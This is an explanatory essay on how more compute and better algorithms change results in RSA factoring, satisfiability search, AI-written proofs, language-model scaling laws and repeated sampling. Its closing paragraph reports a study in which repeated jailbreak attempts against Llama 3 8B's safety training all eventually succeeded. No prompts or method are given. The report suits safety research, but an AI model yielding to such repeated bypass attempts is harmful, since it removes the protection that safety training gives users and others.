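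$$\exp\left(\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3} (\ln N)^{1/3} (\ln \ln N)^{2/3} (1 + o(1))\right)$$

This grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits but more slowly than $2^n$. The term $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, but nobody knows how large it is for the numbers in use, and Boudot and colleagues warn that this makes the formula very inaccurate. It works better for comparing numbers of similar size. Ignoring $o(1)$, the formula predicts that a 250-digit number costs 2.7 times as much as a 240-digit one. Boudot and colleagues needed 953 core-years for the smaller number and about 2,700 for the larger, a ratio of 2.8. (A core-year is one processor core running for a year.)

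The numbers in the table come from a public challenge, except for the last two rows, which are standard key sizes. Cook points out in *New RSA number factored* that the names are confusing because the number in a name sometimes counts decimal digits and sometimes bits.

| Number | Bits | Reported or estimated compute | Cost by the formula, with RSA-250 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 | 953 core-years | 0.37 |
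| RSA-250 | 829 | About 2,700 core-years | 1 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | About 4,900 GPU-days | 2.6 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | Up to 2,048 GPUs at once | 6.7 |
| 1,024-bit key | 1,024 | 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years | 200 |
| 2,048-bit key | 2,048 | – | 230 billion |

RSA-250 held the record from 2020 until September 2026, when Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the cost at about $414,000. Lu used the same algorithm as before but moved the heavy calculations to graphics chips (GPUs), and AI coding agents helped write and tune the code. The job would have taken about 7,000 core-years, by the formula, on the processors used for the 2020 record, so each GPU did the work of roughly 500 cores. Later that month Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the larger RSA-896 with help from the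 company's AI model Claude, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026).

The 1,024-bit estimate comes from Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). It agrees well with the formula, which scales the computing time for RSA-250 up to about 540,000 core-years.

Keys in current use usually have at least 2,048 bits. The formula implies that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 90 billion times the computation of RSA-260, or $37 quadrillion at Lu's prices. If the compute behind factoring records grew 2.6-fold a year, the records would reach 2,048 bits in about 26 years without a better algorithm. This estimate extrapolates a long way from an inaccurate formula. The operation counts in Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* imply that a 2,048-bit key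 is about 4 billion times as hard to factor as a 1,024-bit one, whereas the formula gives 1.2 billion.

The length of the numbers that can be factored grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the compute. Ten times the compute adds about 85 bits at the size of RSA-260 and nearly 140 bits at the size of a 2,048-bit key. The owner of a particular key, however, cares only about whether an attacker has enough compute to factor it.

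### A colouring problem with a 200-terabyte proof

Some mathematical questions can also be settled by a finite search. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

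There are $2^{7825}$ ways to colour 7,825 numbers red or blue. That figure has more than 2,300 digits, so no computer could check the colourings one by one. Heule and colleagues rewrote the question as a list of logical conditions. For each triple, one condition requires that its numbers are not all red, and another that they are not all blue. One program split the problem into about a million cases by fixing the colours of well-chosen numbers. A second program searched each case for contradictions. When it found one, it identified the choices that had caused it, so it could rule out every other colouring that contained them. The search took about two days on 800 cores, or a little over four core-years.

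If the program had ruled out all the cases but one, the question would still have been open, because the last case might have contained a valid colouring. For 7,824, by contrast, the search could stop as soon as it found one valid colouring.

Once the search was finished, more compute could not improve the answer, but it could make people more confident in it. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run that took 508 processor-days to regenerate the proof and 871 to convert it into a more detailed format. Checking it with a program that was itself proved correct took another 2,608 processor-days, about five times as much computation as regenerating it.

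### The threshold in random satisfiability problems

The list of conditions for the triples is an example of a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each of $n$ variables meets every condition. Researchers often study random versions. In the usual one, each condition involves three randomly chosen variables and forbids one of the eight combinations of their values. A given assignment meets each condition with probability 7/8, so with $m$ conditions the average number of solutions is

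$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m = \left[\,2 \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{r}\right]^n, \qquad r = \frac{m}{n}$$

The expression in square brackets equals 1 when $r$ is 5.19 conditions per variable. Because it is raised to the power $n$, a small change in $r$ can greatly change the average number of solutions. With 1,000 variables, the average is over 100 billion at $r = 5$ and less than a trillionth at $r = 5.4$.

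The actual change from solvable to unsolvable comes earlier, at about 4.27 conditions per variable, because a few unusual problems with huge numbers of solutions raise the average. The change becomes more abrupt as the number of variables grows. With many thousands of variables, almost every random problem with 4.1 conditions per variable has a solution, and almost none with 4.4 does.

The hardest problems are near this ratio. With few conditions, solutions are plentiful, and a program that makes sensible guesses soon finds one. With many conditions, most guesses quickly lead to a contradiction, so the program can abandon them early. Near 4.27, solutions are rare or absent, but a program can set a large share of the variables before it reaches a contradiction. It has to search deep into many branches, and their number grows exponentially with $n$.

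No amount of compute moves this threshold. A random problem with 4.5 conditions per variable almost certainly has no solution, however fast the computer. Compute determines whether a program can find out whether a solution exists. A laptop may be able to settle a problem with a few hundred variables at a ratio of 4.27, while one with several thousand variables at the same ratio is beyond any machine. Likewise, in the Pythagorean triples problem, the change between 7,824 and 7,825 is a fact about numbers that took four core-years to prove.

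If a program's success rate drops sharply as conditions are added, the program may have run out of time, or the problems may have had no solution. These two explanations are easy to confuse on a chart of how often the program finds a solution.

### How a better algorithm moves the threshold

When a problem takes $2^n$ steps, running the program a thousand times faster raises the largest solvable $n$ by only about ten, whereas an algorithm that takes $2^{n/2}$ steps doubles it. The algorithm's advantage grows with $n$, so no realistic purchase of hardware can keep up with it as problems get larger.

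Schaeffer and colleagues estimated, with optimistic assumptions, that a plain search of checkers would visit $8^{47}$ positions, or about $10^{42}$. Alpha-beta search, which ignores moves that cannot affect the result, at best halves the exponent, reducing the search to about $10^{21}$ positions. Endgame databases and a search method designed for proofs reduced the forward search to $10^{14}$.

Progress is usually less dramatic. Grace's 2013 report found that satisfiability solvers in competitions improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year, though gains varied widely between problems. If this meant that solvers became 15 per cent faster each year, they would need five years to handle one more variable in a problem that takes $2^n$ steps for $n$ variables. The commercial optimisation programs, which double in speed yearly, would need only one year. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020),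 Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers. They concluded that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

Boudot and colleagues made a similar comparison for the discrete logarithm, a problem closely related to factoring, which they solved with a version of the same sieve. Their 795-bit problem was about 2.25 times as hard as the previous 768-bit record. On the processors used for that record, their program would have taken 3,100 core-years to collect relations, compared with 4,000 for the smaller problem. Better methods and settings had therefore made this stage about three times as efficient.

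A new algorithm can also avoid the hard problem. In 2026 researchers in San Diego and Nancy found a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. Хакер reports that they did this for a 1,024-bit key with about 1,380 core-years of computation, a few hundred times less than factoring would take. For 2,048-bit keys, Tom's Hardware reports that the method takes $2^{22}$, or about 4 million, times less computation than factoring. The attacker needs access to a device that applies the secret key to any number it receives, which most systems don't allow. The result therefore lowers the threshold for attacking certain uses of RSA but doesn't reduce the computation needed for factoring.

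In November 2026 there were rumours that an AI company had found a way to factor numbers in computing time that grows only as a power of their length. No company has announced such a method. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) notes that even a proven method might need too much computing power to break real keys. But the possibility is a good reason to distrust the 26-year figure for 2,048-bit keys, which assumes that the algorithm stays the same.

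### AI-produced proofs of open problems

An AI model searching for a proof tries ideas, drops most of them and builds on the rest, rather than going through every possibility in order. Companies seldom mention failures in their announcements, so it is hard to judge from these whether this kind of search also has thresholds. When OpenAI announced results on ten open problems in August 2026, people quoted a cost of $2,000. Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that this figure left out any failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

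Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, ran a better-controlled test for Epoch AI. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

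Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Each attempt either succeeded or failed outright, partly because the benchmark gives no credit for a useful partial result. The compute needed for a given problem varied, and the cheapest solution of problem 74 cost about a sixth as much as the most expensive. A larger budget raises the chance that an AI model will find a proof, but no particular budget guarantees it. In factoring, by contrast, Boudot and colleagues predicted the size of the matrix in their calculation to within 17 per cent, months before they had it.

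A pricing mistake provides a small test of how a larger budget affects results. Astra's prices were not yet public, so Epoch AI's software used the prices of an older model, which were about half as high. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Astra solved two problems with spending of up to $300, and one more, problem 1, by about $550. The model might have paced itself differently if it had known its true budget.

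The larger set of attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem, for the benchmark run. These figures suggest diminishing returns but don't give a returns curve, because budgets and set-ups varied and some of the money went on solving the same problems again. Astra also made 172 further attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none, which is more telling. Some problems could be solved for a few hundred dollars, but most remained unsolved after several attempts. They might have needed ten times the budget, or ideas that Astra would not have found however large the budget.

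Having to write the proof in Lean adds to the difficulty. After an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The Lean version had to derive an advanced theorem that the paper could cite. A model may therefore have found the right argument and still run out of money before the computer could check it.

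By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI lists no costs for the solutions, so it is unclear whether a better model, a larger budget or more attempts made the difference. The problems are also not fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and Bloom thought it possible, though surprising, that a single new idea could solve all seven. If so, the number of solved problems could jump even if compute rose smoothly.

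## Training larger language models

A language model improves in very small steps during training. At each point in a text, it assigns probabilities to the tokens (words or parts of words) that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability $p$, its error on that token is $-\ln p$, and its loss is the average of these errors. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of about 3.

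No model can reduce the loss on real text to zero, because writers have a choice of words. After "We spent the summer in", hundreds of continuations are possible, so even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability among them.

### The training law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss fell as a power law in training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed law with a floor:

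$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the values in the model that training adjusts, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the floor, and the other letters are constants that Hoffmann's team estimated from experiments.

Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, prove that with the best choice, a law of this form becomes a floor plus a single power of compute:

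$$L = E + K C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.3, $\alpha$ is 0.15, and the developer should increase the model and the text by the same factor. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows ten times the parameters and ten times the text. With these exponents, a model ten times too large for the available compute is only as good as a well-balanced model trained with less than a quarter of that compute.

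The reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from Hoffmann's law that halving it takes roughly 90 times the compute, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the remaining reducible loss.

Suppose a model's loss is 2.1 and the floor is 1.7. Increasing compute ninetyfold lowers the loss to 1.9, and another ninetyfold increase lowers it to 1.8. Together, this 8,100-fold increase reduces the total loss by only 14 per cent, although it removes three-quarters of the reducible loss.

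### The Scaling Paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that these laws show very poor returns, even though people often cite them as the reason for AI's success. On Kaplan's chart, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. (This figure is for the total loss, whereas the 90-fold one applies only to the part above Hoffmann's floor.) If accuracy is measured as the reciprocal of loss, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord notes that computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable.

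Ord adds that Hoffmann's results look even worse, because the curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. A floor on the loss would produce this bend, since the total loss flattens as it approaches the floor.

By Ord's figures, GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under Hoffmann's law, a 70-fold increase removes 48 per cent of the reducible loss, so each new generation would have roughly halved it if nothing else had changed. People noticed a clear improvement each time, but Ord remarks that they would expect one in any other field from 70 times the resources.

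Ord attributes the success to AI developers having a lot of room to spend more. A large company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits were enormous. He cites estimates from Epoch AI that each year training compute grew fourfold and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three, so effective compute grew twelvefold. At that rate the reducible loss halves in less than two years, rather than the little over three years it would take from the growth in compute alone. Ord assumes that better algorithms leave the exponent unchanged, although Fogelson and colleagues cite newer work in which some algorithms improve it.

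The size of the paradox also depends on how improvement is measured. A fall in loss from 6 to 3 doubles accuracy as Ord defines it, but it raises the typical probability of the right token 20-fold, from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. That is still a small gain relative to a millionfold increase in compute. Neither measure shows how much a user gains from the model, and Ord accepts that practical benefits may grow much faster than standard measures of quality.

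In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), the commenter Ben West cited charts from OpenAI in which compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. He suggested that the spending is worthwhile if the value of AI grows as fast as its cost. Ord replied that revenue growth may be paying for the extra compute rather than resulting from it. He doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

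Ord is right that the charts can't resolve the question, since two steady trends correlate whatever the cause, as with NOAA's computers and its forecasts. But his objection doesn't show that the returns in value are poor. West had asked whether anyone has evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities, and nobody in the discussion offered any.

Ord also thinks that adding compute to this kind of training is becoming less useful in practice, partly because developers are running out of high-quality text. This prediction doesn't depend on the unit, and it could be true even if the law continues to hold. In Hoffmann's formula, when $a$ and $b$ are equal and the budget is well balanced, the model term and the text term each contribute half of the reducible loss. Making the model infinitely large would remove only the model term's half. A developer with no more text therefore cannot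 do better, however much compute it uses, than one who has enough text and uses about 100 times the original compute.

In February 2026, Ord expected compute to contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027. He acknowledged that developers might find new ways to use compute, as they had with longer reasoning.

### Why an ability can appear suddenly

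The training law describes an average over all kinds of text, and users care about particular abilities. Suppose that an answer consists of $T$ tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. Fogelson and colleagues treat the tokens as independent and take $e^{-\ell}$ as the chance of getting one right, where $\ell$ is the reducible loss. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then

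$$\left(e^{-\ell}\right)^{T} = e^{-\ell T} = \exp\left(-K T C^{-\alpha}\right)$$

The table starts from an invented reducible loss of 0.16 and halves it with every 90-fold increase in compute. The last column gives the expected number of correct answers on a test with 128 questions, each with a 100-token answer.

| Compute | Reducible loss | One token right | 10 tokens right | 100 tokens right | Solved out of 128 |
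|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 85% | 20% | 0.00001% | 0 |
| 90 | 0.08 | 92% | 45% | 0.03% | 0 |
| 8,100 | 0.04 | 96% | 67% | 1.8% | 2 |
| 729,000 | 0.02 | 98% | 82% | 14% | 17 |
| 66 million | 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 47 |

From the first model to the second, the chance of a correct answer rises about 3,000-fold but remains too small for the test to detect. A researcher who tested only these two models would see no correct answers and might conclude that compute makes no difference. Two steps later, the model solves 17 problems, although its accuracy on single tokens is only six points higher than the second model's.

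Longer answers delay the rise in accuracy without making it steeper. In the formula, $T$ only multiplies the loss, so a model needs 90 times the compute to reach the same accuracy on an answer twice as long. The steepness depends on $\alpha$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.154, going from 10 to 90 per cent accuracy takes about 500 million times the compute, whatever the length.

This is far too gradual to explain an ability that appears within one or two tenfold increases. A rise from 10 to 90 per cent with 100 times the compute would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.67. If such a fast rise is real, the loss on the tokens that matter for the task must fall much faster than the average loss. The assumption of independent tokens is also crude. A model that starts a calculation with the right method probably gets most of the following tokens right as well, and many questions have more than one acceptable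 answer.

At high accuracy, the error rate is approximately $\ell T$, which simplifies the formula. Halving the errors then takes 90 times as much compute, and going from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy takes about 3 million times as much. Fogelson and colleagues describe this as adding "nines" of reliability at a steady rate with each tenfold increase in compute, so returns measured in nines are logarithmic and never level off.

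### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected dozens of cases in which small models scored no better than chance on a task, such as arithmetic with numbers of a few digits, and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. They acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress.

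A 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that the way answers were scored explained most of these cases. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sudden rise became a smooth one. With larger tests, they also detected some correct answers from the small models. These results showed that the underlying improvement could be gradual, but they are of little help to someone who needs the exact sum and wants to know when a model will be able to produce it.

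Two years later Schaeffer was also the lead author of the study with Levi, which tested whether researchers could forecast exact answers. Its authors used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They ran 128 problems from each on models from the Pythia family, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each problem they counted how often a model reached the correct final answer, and they fitted the pass rate to

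$$-\ln(\text{pass rate}) = E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Apart from the floor $E_0$, this is the formula for getting $T$ tokens right. For single attempts at GSM8K, the exponent was about 0.12, close to the 0.154 for average loss. The curves fit the data reasonably well, with no sign of a jump.

The forecasts were reliable only at short range. To predict the result of the largest model, which took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train, Schaeffer and colleagues needed results from models trained with at least a hundredth of that compute. With those results, the error in the logarithm of the pass rate settled at about 10 per cent. For a true pass rate of 3 per cent, that error would give a forecast between 2.1 and 4.3 per cent. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

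Researchers can measure the probability that a model gives to a worked reference solution even when the model never solves the problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues based their forecasts on this probability instead of compute, the fitted constants were stable even when the largest model in the fit had 100,000 times less compute than the target. This supports the idea that something improves smoothly long before correct answers appear, but using the probability did not clearly improve the final forecasts.

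The fitted floors are less trustworthy than the slopes. On GSM8K, the $E_0$ for a single attempt was about 2, which implies a pass rate of only 14 per cent even with unlimited compute. When the same researchers replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and text, $E_0$ rose to 3.87 and the limit fell to 2 per cent. Later models from other families solve nearly all GSM8K problems at the first attempt. The apparent plateau therefore came from Pythia's training or from the difficulty of estimating a floor from weak models, not from a limit inherent in school mathematics.

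The steepness also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. If one success in 10,000 attempts is enough, the floor on GSM8K disappears and the exponent rises to about 0.38. The exponent on MATH rises to 0.58, but a floor of 0.45 remains, which would limit the pass rate to 64 per cent.

This work suggests that most sudden abilities have a cause that changes smoothly, but it doesn't make the abilities easy to predict. The evidence from Pythia is limited to two mathematics tests and one family of fairly small models.

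### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Some abilities first decline as models grow. In 2022 and 2023, Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, and selected eleven winners. In one task, the model had to finish a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models had memorized the saying better and were more likely to give its usual ending.

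In another task, the model had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision, given its odds and outcome. In all the examples shown to the model, good bets won and bad bets lost. The test questions described good bets that lost and bad ones that won. Larger models were better at learning from the examples, so they were more likely to learn the wrong rule, which was to judge a bet by its outcome.

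Jason Wei and colleagues then tried all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the training compute of the models in the competition. Performance still got steadily worse on four tasks, but it fell and then rose on six and improved throughout on one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on the betting task.

The U shape probably arose because each task contained an easier, misleading task, such as reciting the saying or reading off the outcome. A medium-sized model can do the easier task, but only a larger one can identify the task the user meant. The decline on the sayings came from patterns in the training text and the one on the bets largely from the choice of examples, and neither was a lasting limit on what larger models could do.

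### Questions that vision models keep getting wrong

Average scores can improve while some questions remain unsolved. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked results on individual questions. They gave 26 vision-language models multiple-choice questions about detailed images. The language part of each model had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They also varied image size, which affects how many tokens represent each image. "Scale" here means the size of the model and its input, so the study doesn't directly measure the returns to training compute.

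Zhao and colleagues fitted average error rates with a formula like Hoffmann's, replacing the amount of training text with the number of image tokens. They made 40 fits, each for one series of models on one type of question. In 26 of them the fitted floor was practically zero, so most of the averages showed no sign of a limit. In ten others the floor was an error rate of 20 per cent or more.

Individual questions showed a different pattern. Zhao and colleagues define a trajectory as one series of models answering one question at all of the series' model and image sizes. They had enough data to study 15,830 trajectories at high compute. Average accuracy was below 20 per cent in 34 per cent of these, which they called ceiling-bound. Of the ceiling-bound trajectories, 85 per cent stayed below 20 per cent accuracy even in the quarter of configurations with the most compute.

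The second figure is partly circular, because the averages that define the group include the high-compute results. But when Zhao and colleagues chose the group using half of the configurations and tested it on the other half, accuracy was still only 7 to 9 per cent.

"Ceiling-bound" is a misleading name for many of these trajectories. Between the lowest and highest quarters of compute, the probability of the correct option rose by more than five percentage points in 32 per cent of the group and fell by more than five in 28 per cent. About 8 to 10 per cent of all trajectories met a stricter test that required both low performance at high compute and almost no response to scale, so the share that had stopped responding is closer to a tenth than a third.

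At the highest compute, average accuracy in the ceiling-bound group was 8.6 per cent. The questions had between two and eleven options, so random guessing would get at least 9 per cent right. The models did slightly worse than that, so they probably had a consistent bias towards particular wrong answers.

Errors in the answer key could cause this. If the key is wrong, a better model will disagree with it more reliably, and more compute won't raise its score. But errors in the key can't explain every case, because only 18 per cent of the questions were ceiling-bound in all five series. On many of the others, at least one series did better with the same key. Checking a sample of the 18 per cent by hand could settle whether the key is wrong on those questions.

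The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not work through the image step by step, which may also have lowered accuracy. Comparing several regions of a picture is probably harder under that rule than reading a sign. Consistent with this, the fitted floor on the error rate was near zero for reading text in every type of image, but 78 per cent for reasoning about aerial scenes. A shortage of aerial images in the training data could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

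Another plateau came from the experiment's method. The InternVL models divide a picture into tiles, and the number of tiles depends mainly on the picture's shape. When Zhao and colleagues enlarged the pictures from 224 to 2,048 pixels, the number of tiles stayed the same for 70 per cent of questions. The number of image tokens therefore hardly changed, so the experiment could not show how much extra tokens would help. In a separate test, they kept the original pictures but allowed one of these models to use more tiles, and its accuracy on a benchmark of small visual details rose by 30 percentage points.

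### Predicting what people will say and do

Social scientists want to use language models to simulate people, for example to try out a survey before paying to run it with real respondents. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 85 models that had the same architecture and source of training text but differed in size and in how much text they were trained on. Training compute ranged from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations. The models predicted answers to the World Values Survey, choices in psychology experiments, and the later answers of Americans whom researchers had surveyed repeatedly since 1986.

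Loss fell steadily with compute on all three kinds of task, and compute accounted for 85 to 97 per cent of the variation. To find out what this meant for accuracy, Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 larger public models and measured how accuracy depended on loss. The results varied greatly from task to task:

| Task | Best result among the public models | Estimated effect of more compute |
|---|---|---|
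| Opinions in Myanmar | Distance of 0.48 from the real answers | Close to zero with 83 times the compute |
| One experiment on learning from rewards | 72% accuracy | 90% with about 40 times the compute |
| Later answers in the long-running survey | 65% accuracy | 70% with over 1,000 times the compute |
| At least a third of the psychology experiments | Varies | No reliable improvement |

The distance in the first row is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution of answers matches the real one. The estimate for Myanmar extends a straight line to zero, a flaw it shares with the line for weather forecast errors. Its slope also comes from small experimental models, while its starting value comes from a much larger public model. The figure of 83 is probably too optimistic.

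Training data seem to explain much of the difference between countries. General ability, measured by standard benchmarks, accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how well models predicted Canadian opinions but only 6 per cent for Pakistani opinions. This link was stronger for places whose largest cities appeared more often in a sample of training text (rank correlation 0.8). A larger model of the same kind would be trained on more text, but most of it would still be about places that are already well covered.

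Extra compute helped much less on the long-running survey. A thousandfold increase in compute would normally involve training on about 32 times as much text. The best model on this task, Yi 1.5 34B, had already been trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, so the increase would require roughly 115 trillion. Even then, Ziems and colleagues estimate that accuracy would never exceed 77 per cent. The task itself may explain part of that limit, since illness or a divorce can change people's answers in ways that can't be predicted from their earlier ones.

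In the psychology experiments, the benefit of more compute depended on details of the design. Many of them asked people to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts, like a row of slot machines. The four tasks with the most reliable improvement were of this type, with unrelated payouts that didn't change over time. In another such experiment, the payouts were related to one another, and more compute made no difference. In seven other experiments, loss fell with compute, but lower loss was only weakly linked to higher accuracy.

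To find out why, Ziems and colleagues trained models of different sizes directly on data from the experiments. If the models had lacked only suitable examples, this extra training should have let the larger ones pull ahead. The larger models did pull ahead in one of the five tasks that had responded worst, a study of how willing people are to wait for a reward. The plateau in that task was probably due to a mismatch between the study's participants and the people who appear in ordinary training text.

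On the other four tasks, the larger models gained no clear advantage. The same training did help larger models on two comparison tasks that had responded well to compute from the start, so the training method worked. But the largest of these models had only 8 billion parameters, so still larger models might improve on the four tasks.

One of the four was about choices between risky gambles. Earlier research had found that a person's attitude to risk can vary from one session to the next. If so, even a perfect model of that person would sometimes predict the wrong choice, so accuracy would have a ceiling for the same reason that the loss on text has a floor. Researchers could estimate the ceiling by giving the same people the same gambles twice and counting how often they repeat their choices.

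## Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and reinforcement learning

After training a language model on text, a developer can still improve its results with more compute. The model can attempt each problem many times or write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Both methods increase inference compute, the compute used each time the model answers a question. The developer can also use compute once, during reinforcement learning, a further stage of training in which the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check.

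### Repeated attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent, 69 attempts give an even chance of success, 230 give 90 per cent and 459 give 99 per cent. Returns are almost proportional at first, since ten attempts give a 9.6 per cent chance, compared with 1 per cent for a single attempt. Each further 230 attempts removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk of failure, so later attempts add less and less to the chance of success.

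When $p$ is small, raising the chance of at least one success from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 22 times as many attempts, whatever the exact value of $p$. In the formula for 100-token answers, the same rise takes about 500 million times the training compute. A single problem therefore has something close to a threshold at roughly $1/p$ attempts.

All this assumes there is a way to recognise a correct answer. Software tests can do this for some programs, and Lean can for formal proofs. Without such a check, a user who picks an attempt at random still has a 1 per cent chance of getting a correct answer, however many attempts there are. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help either if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones, about half the answers it accepts will be wrong, and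 more attempts won't change that.

The formula also helps to interpret failures. GPT-6 Astra failed in all 172 of its further attempts at unsolved Erdős problems. If each attempt had a 1.7 per cent chance of success, 172 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. At that rate, and at around $550 per attempt, a success would cost about $32,000 on average. The failures are also consistent with a zero chance of success.

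### Why a whole benchmark improves more slowly

In 2024 Brown and colleagues had language models attempt mathematics and coding problems many times. They found that the average success rate over a benchmark followed a power law in the number of attempts:

$$-\ln(\text{average success rate}) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

When success is close to 100 per cent, the left side is approximately the failure rate. The result was puzzling because the failure rate on any one problem should fall exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems, using Pythia models and 128 competition problems. The average failure rate fell more slowly because the set mixed easy and hard problems.

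The table shows an invented test with four equal groups of problems. The model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is 10 per cent in the first group and falls tenfold with each later group.

| Attempts | 10% group | 1% group | 0.1% group | 0.01% group | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
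| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Each group has its own threshold, but from 10 attempts onwards the score on the whole test rises by 23 to 25 points with every tenfold increase in attempts. These logarithmic returns come from the choice of problems. They end soon after 10,000 attempts because the test has no harder group.

A power law appears when there are always some harder problems left. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ exactly when the density of problems near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. In the simplest case the values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $b$ is 1 and the average failure rate is

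$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Ten times the attempts then leave about a tenth of the failures. If $b$ were 0.3, they would leave half.

The same team studied repeated attempts to bypass the safety training of several models. On Llama 3 8B, every prompt succeeded at least once within the allowed number of attempts. Because none of the prompts was very hard, the average success rate improved faster than any power law.

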